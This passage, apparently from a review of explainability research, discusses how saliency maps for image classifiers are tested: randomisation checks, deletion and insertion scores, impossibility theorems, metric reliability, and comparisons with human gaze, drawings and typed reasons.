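Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that random noise passes the check easily. The SSIM formula includes the factor

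$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and the constant is 0.01. Two identical maps give 2.01/2.01 = 1, while two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero and give 0.01/2.01, or 0.005. The check counts low similarity as success, so a method that draws random dots does very well. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may have helped them pass.

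Binder and colleagues also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are randomised. The network then computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the randomised upper ones. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, the output cannot depend on it either, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful map marks that pixel as unimportant both before and after randomisation. In their examples, a lake surface and a lawn stayed unimportant throughout. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising single layers left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones.

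Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the principle that a map must depend on the network's weights and offered two repairs. One averages the maps of about 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

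$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, which is high when they spread evenly over their range. A positive $q$ means that the map became more disordered when the network was randomized. Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method did best on all four.

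Researchers still use the check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it as a measure of fidelity, or faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer designed to score each patch of the picture, and the maps changed greatly once the weights were random. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), maps for image embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to compare pictures, lost their structure as soon as the first layer in the sequence was randomized. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the check necessary but not sufficient, which is fair if the comparison allows for noise and for lower layers that remain intact.

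*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, separates two properties that other work often combines. It uses randomisation to test whether a map is sensitive to the network's weights, and deletion to test whether it is faithful to how the output depends on the input. The distinction matters because the two tests can give conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop, which does poorly under randomisation, clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they hid parts of the picture.

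### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion scores in the same paper as RISE. To compute the deletion score, the researcher removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the share of pixels removed. If the highest-ranked pixels mattered to the classification, the probability drops early and the area is small.

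In the four-pixel airplane example from the explanation of RISE, the map ranked the pixels top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The table shows invented probabilities of "airplane" for that order and for the reverse order, which represents a very bad map.

| Pixels removed | Highest-ranked first | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
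| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the area for the first order:

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.95}{2} + 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.05 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 0.31.$$

The reverse order gives 0.70. Deletion therefore favours the RISE map, as it should.

Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. The probability should rise early, so a larger area under the curve is better. On an empty canvas, adding pixels in the RISE order produces the values in the right-hand column, from bottom to top, and scores 0.70.

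The researcher also has to choose what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour in the deletion test because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. In the insertion test they started from a blurred image, which avoids misleading sharp edges around the added patches. Starting from a blurred image raised the insertion scores of every method they compared, so scores from papers that replace missing pixels differently are not comparable.

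The network was never trained on pictures with holes, so a drop in the probability of "airplane" may come from the black patch itself and not from the loss of the wing. Other perturbation methods have the same problem. Binder and colleagues called such pictures "outlier-like" and filled the holes from a blurred copy to reduce the problem. Training on pictures with holes would make them familiar, but it would produce a different network, which might use different features.

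*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, so its first steps stay close to a normal picture, whereas insertion starts from a black canvas. The paper also varied the grid size of its own maps and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion. It suggests that this is why RISE, which produces smooth maps, does well on insertion. Part of a method's score may therefore reflect the resolution of its maps rather than whether it found the right region.

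Guided Backprop may benefit in a similar way. Its maps follow edges, and blacking out an airplane's edges first would quickly ruin its shape for almost any network that uses shape. A map could therefore get a good deletion score even if it barely depends on the particular network.

### Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score, and a saliency map is the version for images. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of these methods cannot reliably show how the output would change if a feature changed a little.

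The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the picture and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

Linearity means that if the network just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features.

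A network whose only input is the brightness of one pixel might output 0.2 at the baseline, black, and 0.9 at the pixel's actual brightness. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the difference, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, whether the output at the actual brightness is still rising, falling after an earlier peak, or flat. A user therefore cannot tell from the score whether brightening the pixel would raise the output.

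Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many features under two assumptions. First, the feature can take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user asks about. Second, the class of possible networks includes ones that combine any given behaviour near the picture with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption when the behaviour near the picture is itself piecewise linear.

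The main theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or falls with the feature. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses, in the worst case over all networks that fit each one. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both, and no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better result than such guessing.

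This is a worst-case result, and a user who knows more about the network may do better. For a linear network, all the common methods give correct answers. The plain gradient also gives the correct answer if the change is small enough. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or RISE because neither is complete. For instance, the values in the four-pixel RISE map add up to 2, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. That does not make either method reliable, and Bilodeau and colleagues write that nobody has established mathematically when masking methods such as RISE work.

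They also tested trained convolutional networks, ten for each of three image datasets, by checking whether attribution scores predicted the effect of changing one pixel. All the methods they tried, including plain gradients, performed close to random guessing. Predicting the effect of a single pixel is a demanding test, however, and hardly anyone reads a heatmap to learn about one pixel. The experiment did not examine whether a bright region over, for example, a bird's wing shows that the wing matters to the classification.

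The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to ask a precise question and run the network on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, $n$ random trials detect such an effect with probability at least

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^n,$$

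and never report an effect that is not there. Five trials give 92 percent. For ten pixels that may act together, the number rises to about 20,000. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few well-chosen regions but not for every combination of pixels.

### People reading the maps

A faithful map is of little use if people misread it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people read the maps correctly, using networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. The caption always named the object for one network, while some or all of the captions were random words for the others. They checked what each network relied on by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption.

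Fifty online workers then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of these networks. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For the cab network with correct captions, they thought the caption mattered more.

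The experiment does not show whether the maps were wrong or the readers misread them. A caption is small and has sharp edges, so it can look bright even if the rest of the picture has a higher total score. Adding up the scores in each region might have given the right answer when looking at the map did not. The two methods never both conveyed the right answer for the same condition, so a person's conclusion depended on which method the researcher had picked. Kim and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or RISE. They report that their own method, TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept defined by example pictures, matched the networks' actual strategies. But the workers did not have to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment did not directly compare the two kinds of explanation.

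### Reliability of the metrics

If a metric ranks Grad-CAM above SHAP for one picture and below it for the next, it is a poor guide to which method to use. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, checked for this with a technique from psychological testing. They treated each picture as a judge that ranks the saliency methods and measured how well the judges agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

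$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random rankings give about 0.

Fresz and colleagues tested metrics other than deletion and insertion. They joined four photographs into a mosaic, two from a target class such as "tabby" and two from other classes. A map for "tabby" should put its positive scores on the two tabby photographs. If 70 percent of the positive total falls there, the map's precision is 0.7. Other metrics also count negative scores, which should fall on the other two photographs.

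For a ResNet-50 network, the precision rankings had an alpha of 0.88 for mosaics mixing cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all ImageNet classes. For a smaller network, VGG-11, alpha stayed below 0.6. A ranking of methods can therefore be fairly stable for one network and much less stable for another.

Rankings were stable within each metric but differed between metrics. B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, had high precision but almost no specificity (the share of scores on the wrong photographs that is negative), because it produced hardly any negative scores. No method did well on every metric. When one method did badly on a mosaic, another often did well on it, except where the network itself could not tell the classes apart.

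A reliable method is also not necessarily valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method highlighting only one pixel in the right photograph would score perfectly on every mosaic and explain almost nothing. A low score is ambiguous too, since either a bad map or a network that confuses the classes can cause it.

### User judgements and mathematical metrics

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared mathematical metrics with what people could do with the maps. They divided 166 graduates in information or communication technology into three groups and showed each group maps from one method, either Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop or LIME. LIME hides segments of a picture and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. In each of twelve trials, participants saw three pictures from one class with their maps. They estimated how accurately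 the network classified that class and predicted which of six further pictures it would get right.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 0.901 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backprop | 0.069 | 0.850 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.874 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guided Backprop had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score, and it led on four of the seven metrics in the study. But participants estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. When they made predictions about single pictures, Grad-CAM's advantage was statistically clear only against LIME. The groups did not differ in their trust in the maps or satisfaction with them, so participants' opinions did not indicate which maps were more useful.

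Kares and colleagues also checked whether maps with better scores went with better estimates within each group. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backprop and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. Deletion and insertion are both supposed to measure faithfulness, so a researcher who reports only one may reach a conclusion that the other would reverse.

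The differences between the groups were small, and no group worked without maps, so the study cannot show that any of the maps helped. Better performance with Grad-CAM also does not mean that its maps are more faithful, because an explanation can help people predict when a system is right without reflecting how it works, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed.

### What a well-tested map supports

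Suppose a heatmap for "airplane" is brightest on the wings. A researcher randomises the whole network, and the pattern disappears. The researcher then covers the wings with blur, with grey and with sky copied from the same photograph. Each time, the airplane score falls more than when the same filling covers an equal area elsewhere. These results support the claim that this network's score for this picture depends on something in the wing region. Using several fillings makes it unlikely that the drop comes from the filling alone. A map from a second method would also help, because maps vary more between methods than between training runs of the same network.

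The same results don't show that the dark parts of the map were irrelevant. If the wings and the tail are each enough for the label, covering the tail alone may change nothing, even though the network would use the tail if the wings were missing. The results also don't show how the network classifies other airplanes, and each of these questions needs its own test.

A saliency map that hasn't passed any of these tests may look right only because of how people take photographs. The object is usually large, near the centre and more detailed than its background, so a method that follows edges will highlight an airplane's wings for almost any network, including an untrained one. The output of an edge detector would also match the explanation of the participant who typed "Looks like wings."

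Researchers who compare maps with stated reasons can measure this effect by scoring two extra sets of maps against the same reasons, one from an edge detector and one from the network with random weights. These controls serve the same purpose as the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, who guessed how factors would affect a judgement they had never made. If the trained network's maps match people's reasons no better than the controls do, the match is not evidence that the network learned to use what people mention.

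## Putting words and maps into a common form and scoring their agreement

A person's explanation, such as "looks like wings", is a phrase, and a model's saliency map is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can't compare them directly. The researcher can convert the words into a region of the picture, convert the map into words, or sort both into categories such as shape, colour and background. Each conversion adds errors, which can create a mismatch or hide one.

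### Turning words into regions

Some image collections come with part labels, which are outlines that annotators drew around parts such as wings, wheels or beaks. If a participant types "wings", the researcher looks up the outline. For other pictures, a phrase-grounding model can find the region. This neural network is trained on pictures in which people marked what a phrase refers to, and it usually returns a rectangular box.

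A box is a crude way to mark the part of an image that a participant named. If a wing runs diagonally across its box and fills a third of it, the other two thirds is sky, yet the whole box is taken to represent the participant's reason. Even an exact outline may cover too much, because the participant may have meant only the edge of the wing or the way it joins the body.

Many of the reasons people give do not correspond to a clear region of the image. "Shape" could refer to the whole object, and a grounding model may return a box even for "familiarity". Researchers can leave such reasons out, but the remaining reasons are the most likely to match a heatmap, so a study should report how many it dropped.

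The researcher can also ask participants to mark the place they mean. The researcher then does not have to guess the location, but the mark is another explanation, given after the label. A participant who recognised the airplane from its outline and then typed "wings" will probably mark the wings.

### Turning maps into words

The simplest way to describe a heatmap is to name the parts it highlights, but the choice of parts depends on whether the researcher compares their total scores or their scores relative to size. Suppose the sky covers 70 percent of a picture and has 40 percent of the map's total score, while the wings cover 10 percent and have 30 percent. The sky has the higher total, but the wings score much higher for their size, so the map could be described as either "sky" or "wings."

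Concept methods such as TCAV work without a saliency map. The researcher finds the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes example pictures of wings from other pictures, then measures how the model's airplane score changes as that pattern grows stronger. The result depends on the examples, and because most photographs of wings also contain sky, the pattern found for "wing" may partly represent sky.

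A program can also write the description. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Saliency Map Verbalization* with networks that classify film reviews and news stories, where the saliency map gives each word a score. One of their methods inserted high-scoring words into fixed sentence templates. The other gave the language model GPT-3.5 every word with its score and asked for an explanation. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then used the descriptions to guess the networks' answers.

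Participants rated GPT-3.5's descriptions highest and guessed correctly most often when using them. But GPT-3.5 misreported some scores. For a story that the network had classified as business news, it listed "group" and "growth" as important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words. It also added associations and reasoning that had nothing to do with the network. The templates did not make such errors, but participants found them less helpful.

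Feldhus and colleagues separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the description matches the map, and whether the map matches the network. A perfect description of a bad map is still a bad explanation. They also measure how much of a map a description mentions:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{mentioned}} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. The same formula works for parts of a picture. In the airplane example, the description "wings" has a coverage of 0.3, so it omits 70 percent of what the map highlights. Nobody has to aim for a coverage of 1, since a description that mentions everything is useless, but a low value is a warning that the words may match a participant's reason only because they leave out the rest.

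### Sorting both into categories

Researchers can assign each reason and each map to categories such as shape, texture, colour, part and context. For example, "looks like wings" refers to a part, and "blue sky background" refers to context. This method can handle vague reasons and doesn't require exact locations.

The people who assign the categories should not know whether a record came from a person or a network, since they might otherwise see the difference they expect. A typed sentence and a heatmap are easy to tell apart, so someone must first put both into the same form, such as short phrases, which brings back the errors of turning maps into words.

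Heatmaps also fit some of the categories poorly because they mostly show location. Raters will probably code a bright patch on a wing as "part" every time. If people then mention colour and shape more often than the network appears to use them, the coding alone may explain the difference.

At least two raters should code the same records, and the study should report their agreement corrected for chance, because raw agreement can make the coding look more reliable than it is. For example, two raters might each assign 70 percent of the reasons to "part" and 30 percent to "context", and agree on 80 percent of them. Raters who assigned categories at random in these proportions would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares observed with expected disagreement, is then about 1 − 0.20/0.42 = 0.52.

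Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, asked two data scientists to rate the quality of typed explanations on a seven-point scale and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.858, which means the raters tended to rank explanations similarly. Alpha would stay high even if one rater always gave two points less, so it suits ratings of quality but cannot show that raters put reasons in the same categories.

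Even when raters agree, a shared category name can hide differences. The Max Planck Institute's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world* (2025) describes a study by Florian Mahner, Lukas Muttenthaler and Martin Hebart that used about five million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. They obtained similar judgements from neural networks and used the same algorithm to find the properties that explained each set. Both sets seemed to share a property that the researchers could call "animal-related", but the network's version left out many animals and included many things that weren't animals. Equal counts of "animal part" in two sets of records could hide the same problem, so researchers should also check whether the category applies to the same pictures in both.

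### Four measures of similarity

If both records are regions or grids, a formula can score their similarity. Dice overlap compares two marked areas. If $A$ is the area a person marked and $B$ is the brightest part of a heatmap,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

The score is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that do not overlap. If a heatmap marked exactly the wing that fills a third of its box, it would score (2 × ⅓)/(⅓ + 1) = 0.5 against the box, instead of the 1 it would score against the wing itself.

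The other measures use the whole grid. Let $h_i$ be the value of the human map in cell $i$ and $s_i$ the value of the saliency map. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos(h, s) = \frac{\sum_i h_i s_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

For maps without negative values it runs from 0 to 1, and cells with large values influence it most. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence treats each map as a set of shares that add up to one:

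$$\text{KL}(h \,\|\, s) = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{h_i}{s_i}.$$

It is 0 for identical maps and grows when the saliency map gives little weight to places where the human map has a lot. Spearman's rank correlation ignores the values and compares only their order. If no two cells in a map are equal, $n$ is the number of cells and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

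These measures can disagree about which of two maps is closer to a person's map. In this invented example, an airplane's wings stretch across the middle of the picture. Each map is a 3 by 3 grid, and each cell shows its percentage of the map's total.

| Row | Person's map | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 8, 4 | 4, 1, 5 | 10, 13, 9 |
| Middle | 24, 30, 20 | 24, 30, 20 | 14, 16, 12 |
| Bottom | 2, 6, 1 | 6, 2, 8 | 8, 11, 7 |

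Map A matches the person's map exactly on the wings but reverses the order of the other six cells. Map B is nearly flat, but its order matches the person's except that the top middle and middle right cells swap ranks.

Dice uses only the three highest cells of each map. Map A has the same three as the person and scores 1. Map B shares two of them and scores (2 × 2)/(3 + 3) = 0.67. For the rank correlation, the squared differences in rank add up to 70 for map A, which gives 1 − 420/720 = 0.42, and to 2 for map B, which gives 1 − 12/720 = 0.98.

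| Measure | Map A | Map B | Closer to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, top three cells | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.86 | A |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.23 | A |
| Rank correlation | 0.42 | 0.98 | B |

The six cells outside the wings have only 26 percent of the weight in the person's map, but they determine the rank correlation. Dice does not count them. A researcher who wants to know whether a network depends on the wings should prefer map A, and a rank correlation would be misleading. KL divergence has a different weakness. It would be infinite if the top middle cell of map A were 0 instead of 1. Programs avoid this by adding a tiny constant, but its size then affects the score.

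Nearly flat maps like B also occur in practice. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to write captions and compared the weights each gave to parts of a picture with the gaze of 49 people. The two networks with the highest rank correlations spread their weights almost evenly over about 195 of 196 patches, while people's gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. The same two networks also led on five other measures, so the choice of measure doesn't explain their lead. But the rank correlations alone don't show how flat the maps were.

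### Gaze, pointing and drawing

Many researchers collect human attention maps directly instead of converting words into maps. These already have the same form as saliency maps, but their content depends on whether people simply look at the picture or deliberately mark what matters.

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, tested how much the instructions matter. Twenty-five participants pressed keys to sort 60 photographs into six categories: two of single objects (lighthouses and windmills), two of indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and two of landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They went through the photographs three times. First they only categorised them while a camera tracked their eyes. Next they deliberately looked at the areas most relevant to their decision. Finally they outlined the relevant area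 with a mouse.

Müller and colleagues added up the data from all participants and compared the resulting maps with Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-152. They kept only the top 5 percent of each map for the Dice score and calculated the Pearson correlation between the full maps.

| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Dice: objects | Dice: indoor scenes | Dice: landscapes | Correlation: objects | Correlation: indoor scenes | Correlation: landscapes |
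|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Deliberate gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

For single objects, drawings overlapped with Grad-CAM more than gaze did. People's eyes drifted to the centre of the picture and to irrelevant things such as boats near a lighthouse, whereas their drawings kept to the object. Telling people to look at the relevant areas made a clear difference only for indoor scenes. The score for the same network and pictures can therefore rise from 0.40 to 0.53 when people draw with a mouse instead of having their gaze recorded.

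For landscapes, the drawings hardly matched Grad-CAM, with a Dice score of 0.06. This is close to chance, since two masks that each cover a random 5 percent of a picture have an expected score of about 0.05. Some participants outlined all the sand in a desert, while others marked a small patch of it. If every part of the sand is equally good evidence, there is no single correct place to mark, and a low score is weak evidence about whether people and the network use the same information.

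The correlations lead to a different conclusion, because they are higher for drawing than for gaze in all three kinds of picture, and the kind of picture makes almost no difference. Dice compares the places that received the most attention, while the correlation also counts the large areas that received little. Gaze maps left more than 60 percent of every picture empty, but drawings and Grad-CAM maps covered most of the indoor scenes and landscapes. Müller and colleagues doubt that this difference in coverage fully explains the result, because the correlations between drawings and gaze were higher for those scenes than for objects.

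The scores have other limits. Participants did the tasks in the same order, so they already knew each picture when they started pointing and drawing. Grad-CAM was always applied to the correct category, so when the network predicted a different one, the map explains a prediction the network did not make. The human maps combine responses from 25 people, so they don't show how well a heatmap would match any one participant's reason.

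Differences in resolution also affect agreement scores. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues, 2021), people's gaze could land anywhere in a picture, but the peak of a Grad-CAM map could fall only on the points of a 7 by 7 or 4 by 4 grid, so the distance between the two depended partly on the grid. The researchers therefore divided each picture into 16 blocks and counted how often the peak fell in the same block as people's early fixations. When Christian and colleagues blurred their networks' maps, agreement with human gaze, expressed as a percentage of the agreement between people, rose by 3.5 to 14.4 points for every network, though the networks themselves had not changed.

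### Click maps and harmonised networks

Fel and colleagues took their human attention maps from a game, ClickMe, instead of eye tracking. Players marked parts of a picture, and those parts appeared on an empty canvas until a partner recognised the object. The game produced maps for 196,499 pictures. Because the partner was a neural network, VGG16, players may have learned to mark what helps a network. An earlier game, Clicktionary, paired two people but covered only 200 pictures. Fel and colleagues found the same decline in agreement among the most accurate networks when they used Clicktionary's maps.

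They also trained networks to agree with the players. Their "neural harmonizer" adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \big\|_2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2.$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the ClickMe map. $P_i$ shrinks and blurs both maps to the $i$-th level of detail, $z$ puts them on the same scale, and the plus sign keeps only the areas above average. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises wrong labels, the last term discourages large weights $\theta_j$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties.

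The penalty raised a vision transformer's agreement with the players from 28.7 to 72.6 percent of the agreement between groups of players, and its accuracy rose by 4 percent. A high ClickMe score is expected from a network trained on ClickMe maps, but the harmonised networks also became more like people at recognising partly hidden animals, a task they had not trained for. The penalty therefore changed the networks' answers as well as their maps.

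Linsley and colleagues later scored a much larger collection of networks, including newer ones, against the ClickMe maps. A ResNet50 trained on pictures altered to fool it came closest to people, capturing about half of the variance in their maps. Agreement fell steeply among more accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds or watermarks. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Linsley and colleagues smoothed the gradients first. Training on altered pictures also tends to make gradient maps less noisy, which may partly explain the ResNet50's closer agreement with people.

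Researchers still use the click maps as a benchmark. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) follows Fel and colleagues' procedure but calculates the networks' maps differently. Its classifiers take pictures compressed by another network as input, and gradients through that network could have dominated the result.

### Baselines

A Dice score of 0.40 or a correlation of 0.25 is hard to interpret unless we know what a map with no information about the network would score. People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so the score should at least be compared with that of a blob in the centre. Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps as their baseline, and only 42 of their 84 networks matched players' maps better than it did.

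Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, scored several such baselines against the gaze of 39 people who looked freely at 300 photographs. The overlap measure in the table scales both maps to a total of one, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel.

| Map | Correlation (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
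|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze of one person | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 |
| Centre blob | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| People's gaze on another picture | 0.20 | 0.34 | 6.12 |
| Same value everywhere | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 |

One person's gaze predicts other people's gaze better than a blob at the centre of the picture does when scored by correlation, but worse when scored by the other two measures. KL divergence even ranks a completely flat map above a real person's gaze, because one person's gaze map is empty over most of the picture and the measure penalises empty areas where others looked. A study that reports only KL divergence could therefore score a network's map as a better match to human gaze than a real person's gaze map.

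A bias toward the centre of the picture also affects the results of van Dyck and colleagues. They tested vNet, a network whose filters cover areas of a size modelled on the human visual system. Its Grad-CAM peaks fell in the same block as people's fixations for 17.14 percent of the pictures, compared with 11.67 percent for a standard ResNet-18. Both figures are above the 6.25 percent that van Dyck and colleagues give as chance for 16 blocks. But almost all of the average human fixations were in the four central blocks, so picking one of those blocks at random would match people about a quarter of the time, more often than either network did.

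Researchers can remove the effect of the centre statistically. If $m$ is the network's map, $h$ the human map and $c$ the centre blob, the partial correlation is

$$r_{mh \cdot c} = \frac{r_{mh} - r_{mc}\,r_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mc}^2)(1 - r_{hc}^2)}}.$$

Christian and colleagues compared network maps with human gaze for picture descriptions, using a partial correlation to control for a blob at the centre of the picture. Their best network had an average correlation of 0.222 with human gaze, and the blob had 0.233. The network's maps correlated 0.55 with the blob. The partial correlation is about 0.12 when calculated from these averages, and was 0.109 when calculated for each person and picture. About half of the network's apparent agreement with people was a shared preference for the middle.

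The object's outline is a stricter baseline. Most people name or mark parts of the object, so a map that covers the whole object will match them fairly well without any information about how the network works. In another of Christian and colleagues' tasks, people described what someone in the picture was paying attention to. Outlines of the people in the picture agreed with viewers 98 percent as much as viewers agreed with each other, compared with 89 percent for the best trained network. To beat the outline, an airplane heatmap would have to match the particular parts that people mention.

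Shuffling tests whether the agreement is specific to a picture. The researcher scores each human map against the saliency map of a different picture and subtracts that score from the original score. With typed reasons, the different picture should have the same label. If "looks like wings" matches the heatmap of any airplane equally well, the agreement reflects what airplanes have in common and is not evidence of how the participant or the network classified this particular picture.

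Studies use agreement between people as the upper reference point, but they calculate it in different ways. Fel and colleagues repeatedly split the players into two groups and correlated the groups' average maps, which gave 0.66. Christian and colleagues correlated the maps of individual viewers and got 0.248 for the description task. Average maps are much less noisy than individual ones, so a correlation of about 0.25 with human maps is 38 percent of human agreement in Fel and colleagues' study, while 0.222 is 89 percent in Christian and colleagues'. These percentages are comparable only between studies that use the same human reference.

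A researcher can convert two participants' typed reasons for the same picture into image regions and score them against each other. The regions for "Looks like wings" and "Blue sky background" barely overlap, so no heatmap could closely match both.

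## Experiments that collected typed reasons and saliency maps for the same images

Few researchers have collected both people's reasons and a network's saliency maps for the same pictures. Qi and colleagues did so for 160 photographs of animals, food and everyday objects, and Kabgere did so for ten tiny pictures. In 2026 researchers tried a similar design with AI-generated images, asking people what made each image look artificial. None of these experiments scored the words against a heatmap, so the results depend on what the researchers used to connect the words to the heatmaps.

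### Classifying and explaining 160 photographs

Qi and colleagues recruited 62 people at a university in Hong Kong. The photographs belonged to 20 categories, nine natural, such as lions and lemons, and eleven artificial, such as sofas and harps. In the first task, participants named the category of each picture aloud as soon as they recognised it. In the second, they saw the same pictures with the correct labels and typed why each label fitted. An eye tracker recorded where they looked in both tasks.

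The researchers told participants to base each typed explanation on how they had classified the picture, but also to write for someone who did not know the categories, such as a very young child. They gave participants a model answer that described an elephant's trunk, tusk and ear, and reminded them of it when their answers contained too little detail. A participant who recognised a zebra by its outline would still have had good reason to describe the stripes, mane and legs. The frequent mention of visible parts in these explanations is therefore weak evidence that people recognise pictures part by part.

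### Explorative and focused gaze

To describe how a person looked at a picture, Qi and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model. It treats a series of fixations, the points where the eyes pause, as moves between a few regions of the picture. Each region $k$ is an oval cloud of points with centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. The model also includes the probability $\pi_k$ of starting in region $k$ and the probability $a_{jk}$ of moving from region $j$ to region $k$. The probability of the fixations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is then

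$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\pi_{z_1}\,\mathcal N(x_1;\mu_{z_1},\Sigma_{z_1})\prod_{t=2}^{T}a_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\mathcal N(x_t;\mu_{z_t},\Sigma_{z_t}),$$

where $z_t$ is the region that fixation $t$ belongs to and $\mathcal N$ is the normal distribution. The sum covers every way of assigning the fixations to regions.

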